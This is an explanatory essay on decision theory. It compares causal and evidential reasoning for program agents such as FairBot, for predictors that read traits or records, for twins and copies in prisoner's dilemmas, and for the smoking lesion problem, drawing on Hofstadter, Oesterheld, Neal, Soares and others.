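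Checking the record may amount to running you. FairBot has to apply your program's rules to each line and see whether the next line follows, which is nearly the same work as running your program. But when FairBot runs a search, the whole string exists before the check begins, and no line was produced by the one before it. If an instance of you requires each state to cause the next, the check may not contain one. If it is enough for something to work through the right transitions in the right order, the check probably does contain one, and its last step determines whether FairBot cooperates. Functionalism, as Neal uses it, doesn't obviously support one of these conditions over the other.

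On the more generous view, your causal reason to cooperate depends on which proof FairBot finds. A short general argument about your code and a full record of your run both prove that you cooperate, and FairBot accepts whichever it finds first. Two FairBots that search for proofs in different orders could respond identically to every program, yet a causal reasoner might have a reason to cooperate with only one of them. An evidential reasoner would treat them alike, because the dependence is the same for both.

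### Choosing a program and choosing an act

CDT gives different advice to someone choosing a program and to a program choosing an act. Suppose that you are a designer and your partner's program, which is already fixed, will read whatever you submit. Your choice of code has an ordinary causal effect on what that program does. With no limit on the length of proofs, your payoffs are as follows:

| You submit | Partner submitted FairBot | Partner submitted PrudentBot | Partner submitted CooperateBot | Partner submitted DefectBot |
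|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If you expect your partner to submit FairBot, CDT recommends submitting a program that FairBot will cooperate with, such as FairBot itself, which earns you 3. If you don't know which of the four programs to expect, PrudentBot is the best choice, because it does at least as well as the others in every column. The same dominance reasoning leads a causal reasoner to defect in the original dilemma. PrudentBot isn't the best program overall, though, since a partner could submit a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code. Barasz and colleagues found obstacles to every natural definition of an optimal program they tried.

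Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a wider library of eight programs, including the length-limited FairBot but not PrudentBot. In some equilibria the players always defect, and in others they always cooperate. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common, and every simulated population ended up cooperating.

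Suppose you are the program, already running, and your partner is FairBot, which has your code. If you are a causal reasoner, you take FairBot's act as given, because nothing you do now will change your code or the proofs about it. Defection then dominates, so you defect. There is therefore no valid proof that you cooperate, so FairBot also defects and you get 2. A causal designer who expected FairBot would therefore not submit a causal reasoner.

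Critch points out that a program benefits from cooperating because its partner reads its code and predicts the act, which happens before the program outputs "cooperate." He concludes from this timing that CDT is not an adequate framework for describing how such programs compete. This seems right about the program's act but too broad as a verdict on CDT, which is a good guide for choosing the program.

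One objection to the running reasoner's calculation is that it considers the case in which FairBot cooperates and you defect, which is impossible if the axioms are sound. Your code has only one output for this input, and FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that your code cooperates. A defender of CDT can reply that the argument for defecting doesn't depend on this case. You don't know what your code will output until you finish deliberating, and if you come to expect FairBot to defect, defecting still earns you 2 instead of 0. The causal reasoner's belief about FairBot turns out to be true, and its act is the best response to that belief, but it can't get the 3 that a different program would have got in its place.

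Duclaux and colleagues suppose that each player could swap their program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to the partner. They prove that any equilibrium in which neither player randomises over programs then gives an equilibrium outcome of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect. A causal reasoner that is already running evaluates its act as if it could make such a swap, since it holds fixed everything the partner has seen.

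Cooperation also depends on how much the partner can see. In the same study, programs received partial information about each other, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (the partner's exact identity). In one setting, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that the partner was a program they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 0.47 on this scale, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48.

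### Reasoning from proofs instead of causes

An evidential reasoner who is already running may cooperate with FairBot. If you defect, FairBot certainly defects, and you get 2. If you cooperate, FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that you do. If the probability that it can is r, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3r, so you should cooperate if r is above two thirds. To get FairBot's cooperation, you must cooperate, and your code must be clear enough for FairBot to prove this within its limit. Critch and colleagues list this as one of FairBot's attractions, since it rewards only cooperation that others can verify.

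Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner cooperates". It relies on neither simulation nor a causal link. Oesterheld explains to Filan that the program's cooperation with a copy of itself is easier to follow than FairBot's, because both halves of the statement are then the same and the proof is trivial. The program also cooperates with FairBot if the limit on proofs is large enough.

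Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner defects". They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, once the limit on proofs is large enough, the program defects against every program, including CooperateBot. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If the program had a proof that it defects, it could therefore prove "if I cooperate, my partner defects", and so it would defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the program does defect.

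A provable "if" therefore doesn't reliably show what would happen if you acted differently. FairBot avoids this problem because it checks only whether the partner cooperates, not what would follow from its own act.

It is also unclear how often anyone could use proofs in practice. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, while a simulating program only has to run it. Critch and colleagues reply that proving can be quicker than simulating if the program tries the most promising proofs first. In the extreme case, two FairBots that begin with the proof of their own cooperation finish almost at once. Critch and colleagues also show that the partner's prediction need not be certain. A variant of FairBot cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its partner cooperates with probability at least q. The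 probability that two of these programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 if q is 0.95.

Filan suggests that the proofs are best understood as stand-ins for partners' well-founded beliefs about each other. Oesterheld agrees, but notes that the mathematics differs somewhat from how real agents would reason. Löb's theorem is about formal proofs, and Filan says it may or may not carry over to such beliefs.

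## Partners who predict from traits, records or general reasoning

Few predictors have your source code or a scan of your brain. Someone who wants to predict what you will do usually looks at your background, your past choices and how people like you behave. The philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks Newcomb's problem is science fiction that nobody will ever face, even with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. Neal replies by designing a predictor that a rich and unscrupulous person could set up today.

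Such a predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for an evidential reasoner to take one box. Suppose it is right 60% of the time, whether people take one box or two. One-boxers find the million six times in ten and average $600,000. Two-boxers find it four times in ten, always get the extra $1,000, and average $401,000. A causal reasoner still takes both boxes. Nozick presumed that everyone would do the same against a 60% predictor, but Neal thinks many people would take only one.

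The simulation argument can't reconcile the two theories here, because no one was simulated. A predictor that simulates you with probability 0.2 and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box is also right 60% of the time, and one-boxers and two-boxers earn the same averages as before. But with this predictor, a causal thirder has a credence of one sixth that they are the copy, and expects to gain about $165,833 by one-boxing. CDT therefore recommends opposite choices for two predictors with identical records, so a causal reasoner needs to know how the predictor works.

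### Sorting people into categories

Neal's predictor sorts people by attributes such as where they were born, whether they have studied philosophy and how large their brains are. It needs to know the share of participants in each category and the share of each category that takes one box. Suppose that 80% of participants are in category A, where 5% one-box, and 20% are in category B, where 55% do. If the predictor picks the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make these rates equal by also predicting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of category A, which gives about 77% for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

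Finer categories allow better predictions, but twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million categories, too many to study one at a time. A statistical model that considers the attributes individually and in pairs needs only 211 numbers, and few people would think a model that small has a mind.

A predictor can't learn how often each category one-boxes by asking hypothetical questions, since people often act differently when the choice is real. Neal suggests deceiving a sample of people into thinking they face a predictor of proven accuracy, and watching what they do. You might be in that sample without knowing it. Your choice would then affect the predictor's predictions by ordinary causation, but only its predictions about other people. One-boxing would slightly raise strangers' chances of getting a million, but not yours. Neal's version of the problem assumes that participants care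 only about their own winnings, so this gives them no reason to one-box.

Psychologists have run something like the deceptive part of this scheme. In a 1992 experiment that Neal describes, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a series of prisoner's dilemmas and then a Newcomb problem with about a dollar at stake. They told participants that a program had predicted their last choice from the earlier ones, and that 92% of people who took one box had found the prize, against 17% of those who took both. The program did not exist. About 65% of participants took one box. The experimenters later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40 people, but he finds it plausible that a real program could do significantly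 better than chance.

With predictors this weak, the two theories disagree only because the million is so much larger than the thousand. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an evidential reasoner cooperates only if the partner is right at least five times in six, so both theories recommend defecting against a partner who is right 77% of the time.

The evidential reason to one-box disappears if you know your category and how the predictor treats it. You are unlikely to know your category if it depends on brain volume or a gene variant. Even if you do, you may not know how its members tend to choose. Neal considers such a case, in which the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, one category holds 80% of participants and another holds 20%. If you start with no idea how common one-boxing is in either category, you should be about 72% confident in the prediction as a member of the larger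 one and 63% as a member of the smaller. Either figure is enough for an evidential reasoner to one-box.

### Genes and past choices

Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who reads your DNA at birth. After that, CDT recommends two-boxing, even as a plan adopted years in advance, because no commitment can change a reading already taken. CDT would recommend a one-boxer's genes only if you could somehow choose your genes before birth. If the predictor will instead examine your brain next week, a causal reasoner could gain by committing today to one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues judge a plan by what you should expect given that you follow it, so by that standard one-boxing is the best plan in both cases.

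The philosopher John Pollock imagined that a gene with two variants explains the predictor's success, and that you can take a test to learn which variant you have. Once you have the result, you know what is in the opaque box, and Pollock thought it uncontroversial that you should then take both boxes. He concluded that you should also take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Ahmed objects that these are two different problems, because your choice is evidence about your variant before the test but not afterwards. He argues that assuming they have the same answer means assuming that evidential reasoning is wrong.

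Neal sides with Pollock but thinks that stories about a single gene mislead people, because real causes would be far more complicated. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else, and a predictor who is right about the townspeople 80% of the time. The predictor may have used library loans, church membership lists or bowling scores. You don't know which of these is connected with your choice, or how. Neal argues that you would take both boxes if you knew the whole causal story, whatever it turned out to be, so you should take both even though you don't know the story. Ahmed's reply applies here too, and neither he nor Neal needs to suppose that a library record might be an instance of you.

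A record of your own past choices is a harder case, because you did deliberate when you made them. If you faced the same problem last year and the predictor expects you to choose the same way again, your reasoning last year caused the prediction. The simulation argument fails here only because you know which year it is, so you know that your current choice isn't the one the prediction is based on.

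Without that knowledge, the argument would work with no simulation. Suppose the predictor puts you through the problem on Monday with empty boxes and then erases your memory of it. On Tuesday it fills the opaque box only if you one-boxed on Monday. Whenever you face the boxes, your credence that it is Monday is one half, and one-boxing has an expected advantage of $499,500, the same as when the predictor runs one copy of you. So the argument needs an earlier occurrence of you that you can't distinguish from the present one, but it can happen in your own body.

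### Must a reliable predictor be a simulator?

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues for something close to the claim that every reliable predictor must run a copy of you, which would make partners who predict from traits a minor exception. Its reason is that people could defeat a predictor by using any process it can't follow. For example, someone might try to choose "at random" in their head. The result depends on so much of the person's internal state that a predictor would probably have to simulate most of the brain to foresee it.

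How much this shows depends on how many people choose in this way. Suppose a predictor is always right about people who decide normally, and right half the time about those who choose at random in their heads. If a tenth of participants choose at random, it is still right 95% of the time. It can be right 99.9% of the time only if at most one participant in 500 does so. The argument therefore has little bearing on predictors who are right 60% or even 95% of the time, and that accuracy is enough for an evidential reasoner to one-box. Neal also holds that only nearly perfect prediction requires simulation.

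People who want the million have little reason to randomise, because Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who does. To follow this rule, the predictor only has to recognise who will randomise, which is easier than predicting the result.

A predictor can also be accurate about people who randomise, even if it cannot foresee any individual result. In an example of Neal's, half the participants plan to one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. Its prediction tracks your plan, so if you have settled on 0.8, you can infer that the box is full. The outcome of your random choice gives you no further evidence.

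Some mental tricks are easy to copy. Neal mentions deciding to take one box if the digits of your phone number have an even sum, which you are unlikely to know until you add them up. A predictor with a phone directory could do the same addition. But the directory wouldn't show that you would use your phone number rather than, say, the letters in a childhood friend's name. Someone who thinks reliable predictors must simulate can reply that the predictor has to follow your thoughts to know which trick you will use. If most people use one of a few common tricks, though, the predictor could do quite well by guessing.

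There is no obvious line between a table of categories and a simulation. Neal expects accuracy to rise as the predictor considers more attributes, perhaps down to the strengths of individual connections between brain cells. But he thinks the predictor could make full use of so much detail only if it thoroughly understood how brains work. On a functionalist view, the calculation would become an instance of you at some point as detail is added, but you can't tell where from the predictor's accuracy.

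People often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Philosophers of mind have debated how far this amounts to simulating the other person. Cooper and colleagues mention that debate but find it unclear how it bears on whether you should think you might be the one in the predictor's imagination.

### A predictor too weak to run you

The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a problem in 2010 in which the predictor definitely doesn't simulate you, because you have far more computing power than it does. The problem, a version of Newcomb's, goes by the name "agent simulates predictor". The predictor knows only in general terms how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent, in contrast, can run the predictor in full. It uses updateless decision theory, which favours the choice that would have the best results if the agent's own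 computation produced it. Drescher's reasoning goes as follows:

1. The agent can run the predictor and find out what it predicted.
2. From then on the agent treats the prediction as a fixed fact, which is certain whichever act it considers. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000.
3. The predictor can't follow the agent's computation, but it can work out that an agent this powerful will reason in this way. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
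4. The agent sees this when it runs the predictor, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

An agent too weak to run the predictor might have one-boxed and received a million. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by orthonormal, describes this as a type of problem where more computing power seems to hurt you.

The post also gives two formal versions, in which the agent and the predictor search for proofs about each other. In the first, the agent can search much further, but the predictor uses stronger axioms. The agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. In the second, the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor can search much further. The agent can prove that the predictor will be right about it, so it takes only the opaque box and gets the million. The agent does better when it can establish that the predictor is reliable than when it can work out the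 prediction. A commenter notes that in the first version the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and that taking both boxes may then be the right choice.

Some people object that the Agent Simulates Predictor problem is unfair, because the agent's payoff depends on how it decides as well as on what it decides. LessWrong's index of posts about the problem, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, includes one on this question. A possible solution is for the agent to decide quickly, without running the predictor, so that its reasoning stays simple enough for the predictor to follow.

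In Drescher's problem, the predictor correctly predicts the agent but could not have simulated it, so a reliable predictor need not be a simulator. An agent that knows this has zero credence that it is the predictor's simulation, so the simulation argument gives it no reason to one-box. The predictor, however, can't rule out that it is itself a simulation, since the agent may be simulating it.

### Does reasoning about you create another you?

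Some decision theorists think Drescher's predictor does run you in a sense, because it reasons correctly about how you will decide. Nate Soares defended this view in an exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He imagines Omicron, the little sister of the powerful predictor in Newcomb's problem. Omicron can't tell what you will draw if someone asks you for a picture, but she can easily predict that you will one-box. Soares argues that what matters is your decision algorithm, which is much smaller than your whole mind. If your choice comes from a short calculation of which option pays more, anyone who reasons accurately about the result has done that calculation too.

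The simulation argument works only if something deliberates as you do, causes the prediction, and can't tell itself apart from you. Omicron's calculation plausibly causes the prediction, and if Soares is right, it also counts as deliberating. But you remember how you got to the boxes and the calculation has no such memories, so you know you aren't the calculation.

Soares accepts this. He thinks that only the algorithm, not he as a whole person, controls the earlier prediction. In his comparison, one person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, another person uses a calculator to check whether 1331 is prime, which includes the same division as a step. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. Soares therefore argues for one-boxing by treating the shared algorithm as the thing that chooses, which is a different theory of choice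 from CDT.

A causal reasoner could use Soares's point only by ignoring its own memories. Nothing in the calculation itself shows whether it is running in your head or in Omicron's, but you also have memories, and your beliefs about which occurrence you are should take account of all your evidence. Carlsmith, who identifies with his whole self, said that if his decision algorithm were running in a squid-person ten light years away, it would feel to him as if he controlled something else. He found Soares's way of speaking coherent and suspected they would end up arguing about the best way to talk. For a causal reasoner the difference is more than verbal, because its credence that it is the earlier occurrence determines which act it should choose.

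Soares's account works best for someone who has already settled on a simple rule. He grants that when people are still undecided about Newcomb's problem, their choice depends on much more, including details of their personality and arguments they have just heard. A short calculation would not reproduce their deliberation.

The account is even harder to apply to a trait-reader that is right 60% of the time. Soares treats an imperfect predictor as a mixture of one that reasons correctly and one that guesses. For example, a predictor that reasons correctly 95% of the time and otherwise does no better than a coin toss is right 97.5% of the time. Carlsmith doubted that such a split is always legitimate, and Soares agreed that it works only in simple problems where it doesn't matter why the predictor was right. A 60% trait-reader is as accurate as a predictor that reasons correctly a fifth of the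 time and guesses otherwise, but that description is false of it because it never follows anyone's reasoning.

Cooper and colleagues describe another reply, which doesn't require the predictor to reason about you at all. Perhaps whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If so, and you are sure that the prediction will match your act, you should treat the prediction as an exact copy of you, even if no simulation produced it. The predictor wouldn't need to contain a deliberating occurrence that you can't tell apart from yourself. The prediction would serve as the copy, and it does determine what goes in the box.

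This has the advantage of treating all predictors with the same perfect record alike. But it is unclear how much has to match. Suppose a gene variant coincided perfectly with people's choices in Newcomb's problem. A reading of your DNA would then match your choice there and nothing else about you. If a match in the problem at hand is enough, a causal reasoner should treat the DNA reading as a possible instance of itself. If the inner workings must match as well, only something close to a simulation qualifies, and the reply adds little to the original argument. The match must also be exact, so a trait-reader that is right 60% of the time doesn't qualify without the formal theory of partial dependence that Cooper and colleagues later build.

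Neal would reject identifying with something that lacks your experiences, even if its behaviour matched yours exactly, just as he rejects identifying with a zombie simulation. Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs that would lead a causal reasoner to the policy with the best expected payoff. For Neal, a self-locating belief has to fit your evidence about which thing in the world you are, so a better payoff is no reason to think you might be a gene.

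## Partners who resemble you through common origin or convergent evolution

Your partner's choice can be linked to yours even if nobody has made a prediction, because your partner may think as you do. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* lists similarity separately from prediction and genes as a way for a choice to correlate with an outcome it doesn't cause. Two computers running the same program on the same input will produce the same output, and two people who learned to reason from the same teachers will often agree. How a causal reasoner can respond depends on where the resemblance comes from.

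### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Nozick described a prisoner's dilemma between twins in 1969. Your twin sits in another room with the same choice as you, and you are confident that you will both decide alike. Let m be the probability that your twin's choice matches yours, whichever choice you make. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gets you 3 if your twin matches you and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3m. Defecting gets you 2 if your twin matches you and 5 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 3m. An evidential reasoner cooperates if

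3m > 5 − 3m, which means m > 5/6.

At m = 0.95, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.85 and defecting has 2.15. At m = 0.8, cooperating has 2.4 and defecting has 2.6. The two payoffs are equal at m = 5/6, which is the same threshold as a dependence of two thirds, since the dependence here is 2m − 1.

Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) gives the general rule. Let r be what defecting adds to your payoff, divided by what your partner's cooperation adds to it. EDT recommends cooperating if the probability that your partner's choice matches yours, averaged over your two possible acts, exceeds (1 + r)/2. If defecting adds 2 and your partner's cooperation adds 3, r is 2/3 and the threshold is 5/6. Only the average matters, so if cooperators found a match 95% of the time and defectors only 75% of the time, cooperating would still have a slightly higher expected payoff, 2.85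 against 2.75.

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already shown that making the payoffs of a Newcomb problem symmetrical produces a Prisoners' Dilemma. He kept the prediction, treating one player as a leader and the other as a follower and assuming that each one's choice is predictable. Lewis dropped it, holding that your million need only depend on some process that *could* have been used to make a prediction. Your replica's decision is one such process, and the easiest replica to find is another person in the same position.

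Lewis would defect even if he were certain that his partner would decide as he did. His partner will defect or not regardless of what he does, so defecting leaves him better off either way.

The simulation argument doesn't change this. An ordinary twin has their own memories, so their deliberation is not an instance of yours. An exact copy in an identical room is a harder case, because it arguably does run an instance of you, and you can't tell which of the two you are. But each copy wants the money for itself. Whichever one you are, cooperating costs you 2, and the 3 it produces goes to the other. The argument worked for a simulated copy because the copy had no payoff of its own and cared about the real agent's. (If you valued your twin's winnings as much as your own, you would cooperate for that reason, however little you resembled each other.)

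### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent the same letter to twenty friends. It asked each of them to make a single choice, without consulting anyone, to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, $5 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each (Hofstadter 1985, *Metamagical Themas*).

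Hofstadter had hoped that everyone would cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, all rational players will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects, so rational players cooperate. Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on this, and so on.

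A causal reasoner can accept that all rational players will give the same answer and hold that the answer is D. Hofstadter says that the players don't choose the answer any more than schoolchildren choose what 507 divided by 13 is. But offering a larger reward for a different answer wouldn't change the quotient. Comparing $57 with $19 helps determine the correct answer only if rationality requires you to compare the worlds in which everyone acts alike, and a causal reasoner denies that it does. Hofstadter also grants that a player's confidence that others will agree grows in the same way whether the player settles on C or D.

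Most of Hofstadter's friends gave the causal argument. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the letter, but concluded that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's and that he might as well treat the others' answers as fixed. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

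Scott Buresh came closest to treating himself as evidence about the others. He found that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much, and defected. His estimate and calculation were both right. Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his inclinations to predict the others but then treated his final decision as independent of theirs.

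Suppose you start with no idea what share of people cooperate, so that every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely, and you regard yourself as a typical case. By the usual rule for learning from a single observation, you should expect each of nineteen strangers to cooperate with probability 2/3 if you do and 1/3 if you don't. The dependence between your choice and each of theirs is therefore 1/3. That is too little to make cooperating worthwhile in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and it falls just short in Hofstadter's game, where the expected payoff is $38 for cooperating and about $44 for defecting.

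A dependence of 1/3 is enough to favor cooperation in a game where cooperation does more good. In the donation game that Oesterheld adapted from Hofstadter, twenty people each choose whether to give $2 to every other participant or take $5 for themselves. An evidential reasoner does better by cooperating if 19 × $2 × dependence exceeds $5, which requires a dependence of only about 0.13. At 1/3, the expected gain over taking the $5 is about $7.67.

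Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity rather than shared rationality, because you will rarely have an authority who can assure you that everyone is rational. Lewis notes that partners may also decide alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality, which gives an evidential reasoner as much reason to cooperate as shared rationality would.

It matters why you cooperate. If you cooperate because of the superrational argument, you learn nothing about people who have never heard of it or who dismiss it. You also can't make an exception for yourself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reasons are self-serving, and the other players don't share them. If they reason as he does, each will make an exception for themselves.

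Hofstadter argues that you should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on your table, because the reasoning that leads you to your choice has already led them to theirs. This argument requires that you not know their answers. Oesterheld describes a postal worker who reads the participants' postcards, has become almost perfect at predicting their choices, and tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so an evidential reasoner defects. The postal worker tells every participant something similar, so nearly all of them defect, and all are worse off than if nobody had told them anything.

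### Where the resemblance comes from

You and your partner may decide alike for three different reasons, and each has its own causal structure.

Your partner may be a copy that somebody will make of you in the future. What you are like now will cause both your later choice and the copy's, so any change you make to yourself now will carry over to the copy.

You and your partner may both be copies of the same past template. For example, two machines may have loaded the same software last year, or you may be identical twins. The template causes both of your choices, but you have no causal influence on your partner.

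Finally, your partner may belong to an independent lineage that arrived at the same way of reasoning. Leslie (1991) imagined a double in the other half of the universe who is certain to do whatever he does. To get a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone at one here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and insists that it is not real causation, but thinks it guarantees results just as well. In this case the diagram shows two separate chains of events that never meet, so there is no common cause.

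Two events can be correlated without a causal link or a shared cause because, Oesterheld explains, the correlation is in your beliefs. If you watched two such reasoners face the same problem repeatedly and make the same choice every time, your records would show no correlation, because neither would ever vary. But before you know what this way of reasoning leads to, seeing one of them cooperate should raise your confidence that the other will. You are in that position until you finish deliberating. Two calculators built in different factories are correlated in the same sense for someone who hasn't yet done the sum.

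| Source of the resemblance | What produces both choices | What a causal reasoner can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Future copies of you | You, as you are when the copying happens | Every copy's choice until the copying, and only its own choice afterwards |
| A shared past template | The template | Only its own choice |
| Independent lineages | Two separate histories that led to the same way of reasoning | Only its own choice |

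An evidential reasoner treats all three alike, because the source of the resemblance matters only if it changes how strongly the partner's choice correlates with yours. Oesterheld argues that the correlation stays strong despite small differences, as long as they don't affect anyone's reasoning. For example, a near-copy might have forgotten a childhood memory, play basketball better or have received the letter in a different font.

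### Committing before the copying

Oesterheld's *donation game with copies and precommitment* shows how much timing matters to a causal reasoner. Omega, a perfectly trustworthy predictor, tells you that you will play the donation game tomorrow. The other participants will be nineteen atom-by-atom copies of you that Omega will make tonight. The payoffs are a thousand times larger than before, so cooperating gives each of the others $2,000 and defecting gives you $5,000. Omega leaves you a book on how to commit yourself to any action by self-hypnosis.

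Suppose you accept CDT and don't care how much your copies earn. You can foresee that tomorrow, once the copies exist, none of you will be able to influence the others, and defecting will add $5,000 to your payoff whatever they do. If you do nothing today, all twenty will defect and you will get $5,000.

Today, however, Omega has not yet copied you. If you use the book to make yourself someone who cooperates tomorrow, Omega will copy that person, and all twenty of you will cooperate. You will get 19 × $2,000 = $38,000. Your commitment causes the copies to cooperate, just as changing a document changes photocopies made later. Using the book is worthwhile even if it works only one time in ten, because the expected payoff is then $8,300.

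If you open the book tomorrow instead, committing to cooperate will cost you $5,000 and won't cause anyone else to cooperate. An evidential reasoner doesn't need the book on either day, because tomorrow its own cooperation will be evidence that all the copies cooperate.

The causal reasoner also values the commitment only for its effect on the copies, and exempts the original whenever it can. Suppose Omega will tell each participant tomorrow whether they are the original. A causal reasoner who cares only about the original's winnings will commit today to cooperate if told it is a copy and defect if told it is the original. The original will then get $43,000.

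### Why rewriting itself doesn't help with older twins

A causal reasoner who expects many problems like this one could make a separate commitment for each, but it would be simpler to rewrite its decision rule once. Under the rule Oesterheld describes, the agent does in any future situation what it would have committed to do there at the time of the rewrite. It then one-boxes against predictors who scan it later and cooperates with copies made of it later, so it behaves much like an evidential reasoner.

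But it still defects against anyone whose resemblance to it is older than the rewrite. Suppose that somebody makes two identical causal reasoners from one template on Monday. On Tuesday each gets the chance to rewrite itself, without being able to see what the other does. Each judges a possible rewrite by what it would cause:

- A rule of cooperating with copies made after Tuesday would cause those copies to cooperate, so each adopts it.
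- A rule of cooperating with the Monday twin would lower its own payoff by 2 and leave the twin's rule unchanged, so each rejects it.

Since the two are identical, they write identical new rules. Under those rules they defect against each other and get 2 each when they could have had 3. This happens even though each could have predicted that the other would make the same changes at the same time. An evidential reasoner on Tuesday would treat its own rewrite as evidence about its twin's and would write a rule that cooperates.

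The rewritten agent then treats equally similar partners differently. It cooperates with a copy made on Wednesday and defects against the Monday twin, even if both are equally likely to match its choice and the only relevant difference between them is when they were copied.

The result would change if the twins could read each other's new code before acting. Each could then rewrite itself as FairBot, and the rewrite would cause the other's program to cooperate, as in a program game. Without that ability, the causal reasoner cannot causally influence a partner built from a shared past template or one from an independent lineage. Oesterheld therefore concludes that causal commitments don't produce cooperation with distant civilizations, except perhaps a weaker form involving copies in other quantum branches that split off after the rewrite.

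### The smoking lesion

If resemblance is a reason to cooperate, correlation may seem to justify some foolish choices too. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an online collection of answers to objections, Sylvester Kollin quotes the philosopher Andy Egan's version of the standard example. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people, and that the whole difference is due to a condition that tends to cause both smoking and cancer. With or without the condition, smoking doesn't affect her risk. She would rather smoke, whether or not she has cancer. Most people think she should smoke, and CDT recommends it too. EDT seems to recommend against it, because smoking would be evidence that she is more likely to get cancer.

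Susan's case has the same causal structure as that of twins who share a past template. The condition causes both her smoking and her cancer, just as the template causes both your choice and your partner's. Someone who cooperates with a twin because cooperating is evidence that the twin will too therefore seems committed to giving up smoking because quitting is evidence of not having the condition.

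Oesterheld discusses a version by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the act that looks bad is beneficial. Chewing gum protects against fatal throat abscesses, but people with a certain gene are both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. If 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry the gene, about 81% of chewers and 20% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Chewing is plainly the better choice for anyone who knows their genes, yet chewers die about four times as often.

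The usual answer is the *tickle defence*. The condition presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and Susan can notice this craving, or "tickle", before she decides. Suppose that 80% of people with her craving have the condition. Once she has noticed it, her probability of having the condition is 80% whether or not she smokes. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so EDT recommends smoking. Ahmed draws the general lesson that EDT follows what you should believe given your act and everything else you know, rather than the frequencies in a population.

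Oesterheld adds that the people in the gum study presumably didn't know that gum protects against abscesses, so the gene made them chew by making them like gum. If you decide by applying EDT to the study's results, your choice comes from that reasoning and is little evidence of whether you carry the gene. Similarly, a wet lawn is no evidence of rain if you know that a sprinkler has been on.

Some defenders of EDT go further. *Did EDT get it right all along?* describes a new thought experiment, structured like a medical Newcomb problem, in which its author thinks one-boxing wins. Other theorists accept the intuition about smoking and look for a theory that separates the two kinds of case. Oesterheld thinks the difference is that genes influence choices causally, while similar reasoners are linked logically, because if you cooperate, so does every implementation of your algorithm. This describes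 independent lineages well. But twins from a shared template have both kinds of link, since the template causes their choices as a gene would, so the presence of a common cause can't be what separates Susan from the twins.

### When self-knowledge removes the correlation between twins

The tickle defence could also undermine the evidential case for cooperation. If Susan can learn from her craving everything she could learn from her choice about the condition, you might be able to learn from your own inclinations everything you could learn from your choice about your twin.

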